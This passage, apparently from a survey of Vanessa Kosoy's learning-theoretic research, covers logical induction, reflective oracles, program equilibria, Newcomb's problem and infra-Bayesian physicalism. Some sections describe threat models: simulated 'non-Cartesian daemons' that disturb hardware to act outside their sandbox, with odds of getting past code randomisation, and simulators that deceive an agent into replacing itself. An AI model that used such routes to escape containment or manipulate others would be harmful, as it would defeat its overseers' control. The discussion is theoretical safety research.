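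Finally, Kosoy complains that logical induction does not use what it has learned to improve its learning. Whether this is fair depends on what counts as improvement. A trader can contain any efficient learning algorithm. If the trader predicts outputs better than the others, as the program $r$ did in the earlier example, it gains wealth and comes to dominate the prices, so the market in effect learns the way this trader does. Garrabrant and his co-authors also proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

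But the market still receives its theorems in the same order and runs the same calculations, no matter how much it has learned. It cannot choose which programs to run next, which an agent with a computer can do, at least in principle. Logical induction therefore doesn't meet Kosoy's definition of a recursively metalearning agent.

### Belief change without new observations

Demski and Kosoy returned to the subject in 2021, in a discussion of radical probabilism, the view associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that a rational person's beliefs need not always change by Bayes' rule. Someone may sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer opinion, without having observed anything to which Bayes' rule could apply. Radical probabilists think such a change can be rational if the person's beliefs over time meet certain coherence conditions. Logical inductors also change their probabilities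 in this way, since a price can move because traders have had more time to calculate.

Kosoy proposed Turing RL as the way to include this idea in infra-Bayesianism. Demski disagreed. He accepted that Turing RL deals with logical uncertainty, a major reason for interest in radical probabilism, but pointed out that the agent still updates by a fixed rule. Kosoy replied that a radical change of belief is equivalent to an ordinary update on secret evidence. In Turing RL, this evidence comes from computations, so the agent's beliefs about the physical world change radically when viewed on their own.

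Suppose, for example, that an agent raises its probability of rain tomorrow from 30% to 60% overnight by running a weather simulation on measurements it already had. Someone who knew only its beliefs about the weather could not explain this by Bayes' rule. But the agent also had beliefs about the simulation. It expected the simulation to predict rain with a probability of 40%, and it considered rain 60% likely if the simulation predicted it and 10% likely otherwise, so its probability in the evening was $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1=0.3$. When the simulation predicted rain, an ordinary Bayesian update raised this to 0.6.

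The agent's probabilities in this calculation are also coherent in the way radical probabilists require. Its probability in the evening was the average of the probabilities it might have had the next morning, so it did not expect to change its mind in any particular direction.

Demski agreed that radical probabilism can be described as Bayesian updating with a side channel. But he preferred a theory that does not have to specify the channel, because such a theory can describe all the ways beliefs may rationally change. Logical induction does this by ruling out beliefs that a trader could exploit. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about such traders if nobody in its environment can make the trades. In her view, the standards for good beliefs should follow from the standards for good decisions. Demski called this a weakness of his approach, but thought that arguments from exploitation had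 been too productive to give up.

Demski also asked whether a Turing RL agent can always imitate a radical probabilist. The agent could run the radical probabilist as a program and adopt the hypothesis that the program's judgments are reliable. Kosoy was fairly sure that this works in general, but an agent whose hypotheses were all opaque in this way would need too many samples and too much computation. She suggested hypotheses that treat some programs as black boxes and describe the rest of the structure explicitly. This doesn't resolve Demski's worry that imitating a reasoner may take much more computation than being one.

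They also disagreed about goals. Demski's example was an agent that only wants someone to press a button at some point, however late. However long the button goes unpressed, the goal could still be met, and an agent that always expects to press it tomorrow may never do so. Demski sketched an argument that an agent based on logical induction would eventually press it. If it never did, it would always keep some probability, say 2%, that nobody ever will. At some point, pressing the button immediately would look more than 98% certain to succeed, so the agent would press it. Kosoy wanted a rigorous theorem, and doubted that a theory of rational agents has to allow goals that refer to an unlimited future.

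### Markets for incomplete hypotheses

Demski suspected that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, and suggested looking for a market with a gap between buying and selling prices. The coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7 shows why a gap might help. Under the maximin rule, a ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads was worth 40 dollars, and one that pays 100 dollars on tails was worth 30. If the agent also sold at these prices, a trader could buy both tickets for 70 dollars and collect 100 however the coin landed.

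But 40 and 30 dollars are only the most the agent should pay for the tickets. By the same rule, it should not sell the ticket on heads for less than 70 dollars or the one on tails for less than 60. A trader who buys both from the agent therefore pays at least 130 dollars for a guaranteed 100 dollars. The gap between the agent's buying and selling prices protects it from exploitation even though it has no single probability for heads.

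Kosoy wrote in 2019 that logical induction had helped move her away from purely Bayesian hypotheses and towards incomplete ones, although she did not think logic was the important part. Her later work with Appel uses a betting market with a basic design similar to the one in logical induction, but its bettors represent incomplete hypotheses about what the agent will observe instead of methods for judging mathematical sentences.

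That market also avoids two of the weaknesses Kosoy sees in logical induction. It leads to a bound on regret as well as accurate predictions. And because the agent observes an outcome in every round, no bettor has to wait a long time for a proof, so the bound holds after a definite number of rounds. With very many hypotheses, however, the market is as impractical as logical induction.

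## Agents that model themselves and each other

In the examples so far, the agent ran programs whose outputs did not depend on its own choices. A metacognitive agent can also submit its own program, or the program of another agent it interacts with. The output may then depend on what the agent itself will do, and the program may never produce an answer.

### When two agents simulate each other

Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Alice and Bob are programs that have each other's code, and before choosing, each tries to predict the other's choice.

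If two agents each start by simulating the other, the simulation never ends and neither gets to choose. Time limits stop this regress but don't solve the problem. If Alice and Bob have the same limit, Alice's computer stops the simulation while the simulated Bob is still simulating her, and she reads "unfinished". With a much longer limit, she could see the simulated Bob reach his limit, stop simulating her and make his choice. But then her program runs for longer than Bob's limit, so Bob can't predict her in the same way.

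*Reflective Oracles* (2015) adds that no procedure can correctly determine the output of every program that can call it. A program could use the procedure to predict its own output and then return the opposite. An agent that predicts its own action and then does something else would be such a program.

Agents that learn about each other from experience face a similar difficulty. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players of a game that repeats forever. They proved that the players learn to predict each other if each gives positive probability to the other's actual policy, a condition they called a grain of truth. The players then end up close to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

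The condition is hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It considers policies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. If Alice believes that Bob follows one of these policies, her best response is also one of them, so both players have a grain of truth.

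This fails if Alice and Bob also consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Alice may now want to defect once and then offer to cooperate again, in case Bob is playing tit for tat and will forgive her. Bob doesn't consider any policy that does this. He could add one to his list, but his best response might then change to a policy that isn't on Alice's list. Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding policies one at a time can go on forever. The players need a class of policies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

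### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues construct such a class with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. The programs can toss coins. A question consists of a program $T$, its input and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle must satisfy two conditions:

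- If $T$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with a probability greater than $1-p$, the oracle answers no.

In all other cases, it may give either answer or choose between them at random. This applies if the probability is exactly $p$ or if $T$ may run forever without an output.

The oracle avoids a contradiction with the contrary program because it can answer at random. Suppose this program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and both answers are allowed.

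An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, $a$ and $b$. Let $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ be the rewards it can expect after each, on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(a)-V(b)+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half. If $V(a)$ is 0.7 and $V(b)$ is 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action $a$. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. The values may depend on other agents who consult the same oracle about this agent, but no simulation has to run through the whole regress.

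The class consists of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. It includes every computable environment, and also environments that contain Bayes-optimal agents with beliefs about the whole class. Such an agent therefore has a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives the true environment positive probability, even when that environment contains other agents of the same kind. AIXI lacks a grain of truth when it faces other AIXI agents.

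Leike and colleagues also prove that one of these oracles is limit computable. Their algorithm fills in a table of approximate answers, one question at a time, and checks the table's consistency by running the relevant programs for a limited number of steps. If it can't extend the table consistently, it goes back and changes earlier answers, but every answer eventually converges to a fixed value.

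Even with a grain of truth, Bayes-optimal agents may not end up in equilibrium if they don't know the rules of the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, Alice and Bob each show one side of a penny. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they don't. Alice repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Bob always shows heads, so Alice wins two rounds in three. Bob could win every round by showing the opposite of Alice's pattern. But his prior gives a high probability to the hypothesis that any change in his behaviour leads to a reward of 0 forever, so he never tries. Alice's prior likewise keeps her from changing her behaviour.

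If the agents use posterior sampling instead, they explore enough for their policies to approach an equilibrium. However, the theorem compares an agent only with the best it can do from its current situation, so it can hold even if the agent has fallen into a trap while exploring.

Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that there are many reflective oracles, and the solution requires all agents to use the same one. Someone would have had to coordinate their designs in advance. Suppose Alice and Bob drive towards each other on a narrow road and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Some reflective oracles answer that both keep left, others that both keep right, and all these answers are consistent. If Alice and Bob consult oracles that disagree, Alice keeps left because she expects Bob to do so, while Bob keeps right for the same reason, and they collide. (The example is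 invented.)

### Universal agents that predict themselves

Leike and colleagues' agents predict what they will observe but treat their own actions as free choices. The more recent *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent, which also has consistent beliefs about its own policy.

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with "universes", hypotheses that describe the agent and everything around it together. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about what others will do. For example, if it chooses to cooperate, it has reason to expect that a similar agent will cooperate too.

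In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Alice believes that Bob will make the same choice as she does with probability $s$. She then expects $3s$ points from cooperating and $s+5(1-s)$ from defecting, so by this reasoning cooperating is better if $s$ is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. If Bob is an exact copy of Alice, she expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The standard argument for defecting is that Alice's choice does not cause Bob's, so she gains by defecting whatever he does.

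A prior that favours short programs makes an agent assign substantial probability to such similarities. If Alice's program is 1,000 bits long, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The prior therefore gives the universe with two copies far more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

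They also prove that their agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, provided they have a grain of truth. Each agent then responds as well as possible given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. To supply the grain of truth, they introduce the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles that can make consistent predictions about universes in which other agents use the same inductor. The inductor removes the need for an oracle but doesn't obviously answer Kosoy's objection, since the agents still share a method of prediction.

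### Partial facts about another program

An agent with incomplete hypotheses doesn't need a complete description of the other agent. Suppose Alice knows only that Bob's program always cooperates in the round after she cooperates. She leaves open what it does after she defects.

Under the maximin rule, Alice assumes that Bob defects whenever this fact allows it. If she always cooperates, she gets 3 points per round from the second round on. If she always defects, she can count on only 1 per round in the long run. If she alternates, she gets 5 when she defects but may get nothing when she cooperates again, for an average of 2.5. So she cooperates, without having simulated Bob or knowing whether he is simulating her.

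If Bob always cooperates, Alice could earn 5 points per round by defecting, but her hypothesis guarantees only 3. To aim higher, she has to learn more about Bob's program. As a metacognitive agent, she can do this by running his program on her computer with invented histories, if it finishes in time.

When one player's gain is the other's loss, maximin is already the right way to deal with an opponent. In the pennies game, Bob can guarantee himself an average of half a win per round by tossing his coin, no matter how Alice thinks. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that two infra-Bayesian agents that can randomise always converge to a Nash equilibrium in games like this, as long as their hypotheses cover the game. Games in which both sides can gain from cooperation are harder. Kosoy thinks the most promising approach for agents in general is infra-Bayesian haggling, a newer one by Hanna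 Gabor.

### Programs that must always have an answer

In the 2019 discussion about logic, Demski wanted to explain why agents that know each other's source code can treat a single game like a repeated one. Kosoy thought it better to let agents learn to reason about source code over many such games than to have them prove theorems about each other. She also proposed a game that makes the comparison with repeated games precise.

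Each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input. Both programs then run, and each must have an answer at every step, which it can change later. After each step, the run ends with probability $\varepsilon$. When it ends, the players receive the payoffs for their programs' current answers.

This rule lets the programs avoid the regress. Kosoy's version of tit for tat starts with the answer "cooperate", simulates the other program, and copies that program's answers once it produces them. If two such programs meet and each copies with a delay of one step, each answer depends only on the answer one step earlier, and the chain ends at the first step, where both cooperate. They continue to cooperate, and each player gets 3 points.

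Kosoy stated that copying is an equilibrium if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, without working out a threshold. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, we can calculate it. If $u_t$ is a player's payoff for the answers at step $t$, the expected payoff is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\,u_t$$

This is the usual formula for a repeated game in which each round counts for $1-\varepsilon$ times as much as the one before.

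If another program playing against the copier switches from cooperating to defecting, it gets 5 for one step, because the copier is still cooperating. At the next step the copier defects, so the other program gets 1 if it defects again and 0 if it cooperates. The copier cooperates again one step after the other program does.

| Answers given to the copier | Expected payoff | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=1/3$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
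|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $3$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | $1+4\varepsilon$ | 1.40 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate, defect, cooperate, … | $5/(2-\varepsilon)$ | 2.63 | 3 | 3.33 |

Alternating is no better than cooperating if $5/(2-\varepsilon)\le 3$, which means $\varepsilon\le 1/3$. No other program can do better either. Once the other program has defected, it can return to cooperation immediately, which is worth $3(1-\varepsilon)$ from that point on, or at least 2. If it defects forever, the rest is worth only 1, and returning later gives something in between. So the most profitable way to defect is to do it once and return, and this doesn't pay if

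$$5+0\cdot(1-\varepsilon)\;\le\;3+3\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

This again gives $\varepsilon\le 1/3$. Copying is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the run lasts at least three steps on average.

Slower simulation makes the condition stricter. If the copier lags $d$ steps behind, the game splits into $d$ interleaved games of the same kind. Within each one, a move counts for $(1-\varepsilon)^d$ times as much as the one before, so the condition becomes $(1-\varepsilon)^d\ge 2/3$. With a delay of ten steps, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about 4%.

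Always defecting is an equilibrium too, since nobody can get more than 1 point from a program that never cooperates. But it is fragile, because a copier gets $1-\varepsilon$ against such a program, almost as much as a defector gets. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, copying is better on average once about one opponent in 200 is also a copier. Kosoy suggested looking for equilibria that survive small deviations like this, with limits on how much memory the programs may use.

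She later made the same argument for the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. If players usually choose the better strategies but sometimes choose slightly worse ones, some will play tit for tat even among defectors, which makes tit for tat the better choice. She conjectures that in any repeated game between finite-state strategies, players like these approach an outcome where no player could do better without another doing worse.

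### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take one or both of two boxes. One box is transparent and contains a thousand dollars. The other is opaque and contains a million dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor made its prediction by running the agent's program, and it has already filled the boxes.

An ordinary environment assigns probabilities to observations based on what has happened so far. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and either way the agent gets a thousand dollars more by taking both boxes. An agent whose hypotheses are all ordinary environments therefore takes both and finds the opaque one empty. It can't include an exact simulation of the predictor among its hypotheses, because the predictor is simulating the agent. As Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian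 Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, such problems are inherently non-realizable.

An infra-Bayesian law can represent the problem because it starts from the agent's whole policy. The hypothesis leaves open how the predictor works and requires only that its prediction be correct. If the policy is to take one box, the only possible outcome is that the box is full and the agent gets a million dollars. If the policy is to take both, the box is empty and the agent gets a thousand. An agent following the maximin rule therefore takes one box.

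The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If the agent knows only that the prediction is at least 90% likely to be right, taking one box guarantees an expected 900,000 dollars. Taking both still guarantees only 1,000 dollars, because in the worst case the predictor is always right.

For a metacognitive agent, the prediction is one of the program outputs it has beliefs about, namely the output of its own program in this situation. The agent can't find this output by running the program before it acts, because the simulated copy would also run the program first, and the simulation would never finish. But the agent can use the fact that the output matches whatever it does. Its beliefs about program outputs have to depend on its policy here, unlike in the lock example, where they were the same for every policy. Infra-Bayesian physicalism treats this dependence more generally.

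Kosoy told Filan that the resulting behaviour more or less matches functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of its program wherever that program runs. She does not know how to get this result from other approaches to non-realizable learning.

An agent playing against an exact copy of itself faces a form of Newcomb's problem, with the copy as the predictor. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each copy can learn that the other always makes the same choice, and both end up cooperating. If the copies have different roles, each must consider what its policy would do in every role. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a law in which nature predicts the agent's behaviour in all roles before assigning it one at random. The best policy then maximises the average reward over the roles, weighted by their probabilities.

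For instance, suppose two copies of an agent can divide a gain in one of two ways: the buyer gets 8 and the seller 2, or the buyer gets 5 and the seller 4. If both roles are equally likely, the averages are 5 and 4.5, so the copies choose the first division. If the agent assigns a 70% probability to being the seller, the averages are 3.8 and 4.3, so they choose the second. The agent can't learn the correct probabilities from its observations, so its prior determines what it treats as fair. Kosoy points out another difficulty, that a law of this kind needs infinitely many states, because each state has to record what the agent would do in every situation.

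### Planning past one's own modification

An agent may also have to consider a program that will replace it. In the same conversation with Filan, Kosoy describes modification as a special case of destruction, in which the agent ceases to exist and something different exists afterwards. A Cartesian model has no natural way to represent this.

The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, AIXI assigns a 5% probability to dying in the next step. Its rewards end at death, so its choices don't take into account anything that happens afterwards.

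To plan for its replacement, an agent needs goals that don't depend on its own later observations. It can then treat its successor as part of the environment. If the successor is a program, a metacognitive agent can also run it before the replacement takes place.

Suppose an agent wants the lock to open as often as possible, whoever presses the buttons. It succeeds in 60% of rounds, and 1,000 rounds remain. Its owner offers to replace it permanently with another program, which the agent considers equally likely to succeed in 90% or in 30% of rounds. If the agent accepts or refuses without a test, it expects the lock to open 600 times either way. But it can run the program on twenty numbers for which it already knows the right digit. This almost always shows which kind of program it is, so the agent can accept only a good one and expect about 750 successes. (The example is again invented.)

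If an agent permanently replaces itself with a successor, it can't go back, so it can't learn about the replacement by trying it out. Running the successor first gives the agent evidence while it can still refuse. By contrast, the agent's core stays in place when it improves its own learning algorithm through quoted priors.

The test is harder if the successor is more capable than the agent. The agent may be unable to run the successor for long enough, or to judge its answers. It may still learn something partial, for example that the successor never presses a certain button in the situations tested.

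Running another agent may also be riskier than running a calculation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that an agent that is certain its computations have no side effects might simulate a hostile agent that finds a way to act on the outside world. Kosoy suggests that slightly randomising each program's code before running it might help provide guarantees against this.

### Other minds and faster computers

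The internal interface can also help to describe agents that nobody designed. Kosoy proposes measuring whether a system is an agent by searching for a goal and a prior under which its behaviour is effective, with a penalty for complicated goals and priors. Without this penalty, any object would count as perfectly pursuing the goal of doing exactly what it does.

Applying this measure to a person requires deciding where the person's inputs and outputs are. They could be light on the retina and muscle movements, or signals at the boundary of the brain, and it is unclear whether inner speech should count. Kosoy's speculation about people and the internal interface suggests that a metacognitive version of the measure would count part of a person's inner life.

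This could make goals much easier to recognise. For example, the lock described earlier gives the agent too little time to run the slow program $P_1$. Someone who saw only the buttons would see the agent pressing them at random, with no apparent goal. But at the internal interface, the agent submits $P_1$ with the displayed number every time, and it would press the digit if it arrived before the deadline.

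Kosoy uses this idea in superimitation, part of an informal proposal for building AI that pursues its user's goals. The imitator receives another agent's policy and has to pursue the same goals, but considerably better. This is difficult because the imitator can identify the agent's goals with certainty only if the agent's behaviour is optimal, and then there seems to be nothing left to improve. If the behaviour is not optimal, mistakes about the agent's goals may cancel out the benefit of better planning.

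Kosoy finds it disappointing to give the imitator only additional senses and ways of acting, because it should also be better at thinking. Goals that refer to observations raise a further problem, since an AI that has the apparent experience of a happy person has not thereby made that person happy.

She therefore suggests that the imitator's advantage could be a faster computer. An agent that makes the best possible use of a slow computer reveals its goals but can still leave room for improvement. At the lock, the original agent completes 10,000 steps before the deadline, but $P_1$ needs a million. An imitator whose computer is 200 times as fast completes two million steps by then. It submits the same program, reads the output and presses the right digit, which raises the average reward from 0.1 to 1.

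Copying only the original's behaviour would not achieve this, because a faster machine would only press random buttons sooner. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* considers a more capable kind of imitation, in which a learning algorithm reproduces much of how a person thinks. Speeding up such an imitation, or imitating the person on a good day, could produce some superhuman results, but Kosoy does not expect it to scale easily far beyond human ability.

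Superimitation has no algorithm or proof yet. Kosoy expects a mathematical analysis will have to consider the limit where both agents can run every computation, with the imitator approaching that limit sooner. With enough time, the original agent would also open every lock.

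## When the agent and its computer are part of the world

A metacognitive agent has two interfaces instead of one, but it is still a Cartesian agent, meaning that the theory places it outside the world. The theory places its computer outside the world too, so when the agent submits a program, the only effects are that time passes and an output appears. Real agents and computers are physical objects, so neither assumption is exactly true.

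### Programs with side effects

A running program draws power, heats the processor and changes the contents of memory. This is usually harmless, but some programs trigger hardware faults. In certain memory chips, for example, reading the same cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring cells, which may hold part of another program or of the agent.

Kosoy's argument that an agent can learn to plan around traps assumes that running programs is safe. Suppose one run in a million does irreversible damage. Comparing the slow and the fast program for the lock took 28,200 tests, or 56,400 runs, so the agent would have a 5% chance of ruining itself before finishing. It also couldn't find the dangerous programs by trial and error, for the same reason it couldn't learn about the two doors by walking through one.

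Side effects can also be deliberate. An agent that tries out many programs may run one that simulates another agent with its own goals. The simulated agent could try to mislead the first agent through the program's output, but the first agent has some protection because it has beliefs about outputs and can check them. The simulated agent might also work out what kind of machine it is running on, and choose calculations that disturb the hardware in a way that serves its goals. Kosoy calls such an agent a non-Cartesian daemon because it acts on the world without going through the interface. If the first agent is certain that programs have no side effects, none of its hypotheses allow for this, and no evidence will make it stop running the program.

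This is why Kosoy suggests randomising each program's code before running it. The new version computes the same output, but it may store its data in different places or perform its steps in a different order. To flip a particular bit, a simulated agent has to predict what physical events its calculations will cause, and randomising makes this harder.

Suppose an attack works on only one of $2^{20}$ equally likely versions of the code. The attack then has about a one in a million chance of succeeding on a single run, but if the agent runs the program a million times, it has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. The agent can lower these odds by using more random bits, but rewriting programs takes time, and the new versions may be slower. Randomising also does little against effects that don't depend on the details of the code, such as the total heat a long calculation produces. Kosoy has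 not proved that randomising gives any guarantee.

### What the boundary costs

The other assumption, that the agent stands outside the world, affects what the agent believes. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its observations. The laws of physics alone don't do this, so the agent must add what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which translate between particles or fields and observations such as the pixels of its camera.

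*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) describes several strange consequences. Suppose someone might throw a towel over the agent's camera. One hypothesis is that the laws of physics never change. Another is that they stay the same until every pixel turns black, when electromagnetism doubles in strength. For a Cartesian agent, "every pixel is black" is a simple event. If describing the exception takes 20 bits, the agent considers the second hypothesis about a millionth as likely as the first, and no observation can change this ratio until the camera goes dark. A physicist would consider the second hypothesis far less likely, because a camera is a very complicated arrangement of particles with no special role in physics.

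A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory for explaining how the agent came to exist. People do reason this way about evolution, and then use the theory to predict, for instance, that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

A third problem, which Kosoy credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, concerns simulations. The inhabitants of a universe with simple laws might want to influence ours. They could simulate our agent and record its observations somewhere that is easy to describe in terms of their physics. If this saves 100 bits of bridge rules, the agent will consider itself $2^{100}$ times as likely to be in the simulation as in our world, other things being equal. The simulators could predict our world correctly for years and then add one false prediction, such as that disaster will follow unless the agent replaces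 itself with a program of their choice. The agent would replace itself before it learned that the prediction was false.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed removing the boundary by having the environment compute the agent. A designer chooses the agent's initial program, up to a maximum length. The environment then runs this program and can slow it down, alter it or delete it. The best program is the one for which the designer expects the highest utility, taking these possibilities into account.

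For example, suppose the owner of the lock replaces any program that waits more than three cycles with one that presses random buttons. The value of a slow program then includes the poor results of its replacement. Computing time needs no separate treatment, because the environment keeps changing while the program calculates. In a metacognitive agent, by contrast, the environment does not run the core that learns and decides.

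Orseau and Ring's theory evaluates programs from the designer's point of view. The environment receives the initial program as an input, so the theory doesn't need to locate the agent in the world. Kosoy told Filan that Orseau and Ring's solution had problems, which she didn't name, and that they had not followed it up much. In her own approach, a hypothesis describes only the universe, and the agent has to work out whether its program is running in that universe, and where.

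### Beliefs about programs and physics

Kosoy and Appel named this approach infra-Bayesian physicalism, and Kosoy has since renamed it Formal Computational Realism. She told Filan that Turing reinforcement learning was its starting point.

For a metacognitive agent, a hypothesis assigned to each policy a set of probability distributions over answer sheets and histories of actions and observations. A physicalist hypothesis has the simpler form

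$$\Theta\in\Box(\Gamma\times\Phi)$$

As before, $\Gamma$ is the set of answer sheets, each listing an output for every program. Kosoy and Appel keep the number of programs finite for simplicity. $\Phi$ is the set of possible states or complete histories of the universe. Each hypothesis can have its own $\Phi$, so one hypothesis might describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields. The policy no longer appears separately, because the agent's program is now among the programs on the answer sheet.

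The sheets list an output even for programs that never stop. This does no harm, since nothing that happens in the universe could contradict the entry.

Physicalism is usually stated with losses instead of rewards. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss, which is the maximin rule with the signs reversed.

### Which programs a universe runs

Physicalism needs a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program. Kosoy's informal answer is that the universe must look different depending on what the program outputs. If a lamp would be lit for an output of 1 and dark for an output of 0, something in that universe must be computing the output. If the lamp would be the same either way, there is no sign that the program is running.

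The bridge transform makes this precise by adding a third variable, $\alpha$, to a hypothesis about answer sheets and physical states. $\alpha$ is the set of answer sheets that the physical facts leave open. If every sheet in $\alpha$ has the same output for a program, the universe is running that program. If the outputs differ, the universe is running it only in part or not at all.

The bridge transform of $\Theta$ contains every distribution $\theta$ over triples $(\gamma,\alpha,x)$ of a sheet, a set of sheets and a physical state that meets two conditions. First, $\gamma$ must always be a member of $\alpha$. Second, for every function $s$ that replaces answer sheets with other answer sheets,

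$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta$$

Reading from right to left, we replace each sheet $\gamma$ with $s(\gamma)$ and leave $\alpha$ and $x$ as they are. Then $\chi$ deletes every triple whose new sheet is not in $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$ from the rest. The result must be something the original hypothesis allows. In other words, one can change the mathematical facts freely as long as the physical facts don't settle them. (Deleting triples leaves a total probability below one, so the sets in this theory also contain such incomplete distributions.)

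The smallest interesting universe has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one bit of physics, a lamp that is lit or dark. The agent leaves the output completely open. Suppose first that the lamp is lit exactly if the output is 1. If the lamp were lit and the output were 1 but the program were not running, $\alpha$ would contain both sheets. We could then replace the sheet with the one on which the output is 0, since that is also in $\alpha$, and get a lit lamp with an output of 0. The hypothesis rules this out, so the program must be running.

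If the lamp is lit regardless of the output, the same replacement gives a combination the hypothesis allows, so the program might not be running.

There are also cases in between. Suppose the lamp is lit with a probability of 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if the output is 0. One way to build such a lamp is to let it show the output 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time it ignores the program, and is lit in three cases out of four. This gives $0.6+0.4\times0.75=0.9$ for an output of 1, and $0.4\times0.75=0.3$ for an output of 0. No lamp with these probabilities can ignore the program more often. Kosoy and Appel proved that, with one such program, the highest probability of its not running is always

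$$1-d_{TV}$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states. For a lamp, this is just the difference between the two probabilities of its being lit.

| | Lit if the output is 1 | Lit if the output is 0 | Highest probability that the program isn't running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp shows the output | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy lamp | 90% | 30% | 40% |
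| Lamp ignores the program | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The definition depends on leaving outputs open, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses can. Suppose an agent with a single probability distribution considers both outputs equally likely, and the lamp is always lit. If we replace every sheet with the one on which the output is 0, the hypothesis allows a total probability of at most one half. This total includes all the cases in which the program isn't running, plus those in which it runs and outputs 0. The same holds for an output of 1. If we add the two totals, we count the cases in which the program isn't running twice and all other cases once, and the sum is at most 1. Since all the cases counted once already have a total probability of 1, the program must be running, even though the lamp has nothing to do with it. When a reader asked whether ordinary probability theory would be enough, Kosoy gave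 this as the reason it isn't.

### How the agent finds itself

Now suppose the program in the small universe is the agent's own, its input is the observation of a red wall, and its output determines whether the agent flips a switch. If the lamp would be lit for one output and dark for the other, the universe is running the agent's program on this input. For Kosoy, this is what it means for a hypothesis to predict that the agent exists and sees a red wall. The hypothesis needs no bridge rule to specify which physical object is the agent.

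The agent can largely ignore any hypothesis under which nothing in the universe depends on its decision. Theories that explain why the agent exists therefore influence its decisions more than theories under which it doesn't exist. The towel is no longer a problem either, because an exception for one particular camera would have to be stated in terms of physics, which takes a great many bits. A simulation hypothesis is still possible, but simpler bridge rules no longer give it an advantage.

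In Kosoy's theory, a universe either runs the agent's program on a certain input or it doesn't, and the number of copies doesn't matter. She argues for this through examples. Two servers in different rooms that run the same program seem to be two copies, and they should still be two if we put them in the same room. But then a single machine that performs every calculation twice, to protect against errors, might also count as two, and so might one with thicker wires. She sees no good place to draw the line between one copy and two.

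To compare policies, the agent takes each one in turn, assumes that its program follows it, keeps only the cases consistent with this assumption, and calculates the highest expected loss among them. But somebody might run the agent's program with false memories, such as a memory of having opened the lock with the digit 4. If the agent held itself responsible for what it does in such cases, it could never rely on its memory, and so could never learn.

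Kosoy and Appel therefore treat the agent as responsible for its action after a given history only if the universe has also run its program at every earlier point in that history, and the program really chose the actions it remembers. The agent may sleep or be switched off in between. Its computer must also have shown true outputs in that history, so hardware faults remain a difficulty for physicalist agents. Kosoy and Appel call the whole definition tentative because they have few results to support it.

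They also propose a measure of how intelligent a program $G$ is:

$$g(G)=-\log\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\text{loss of }\pi\le\text{loss of }G\big]$$

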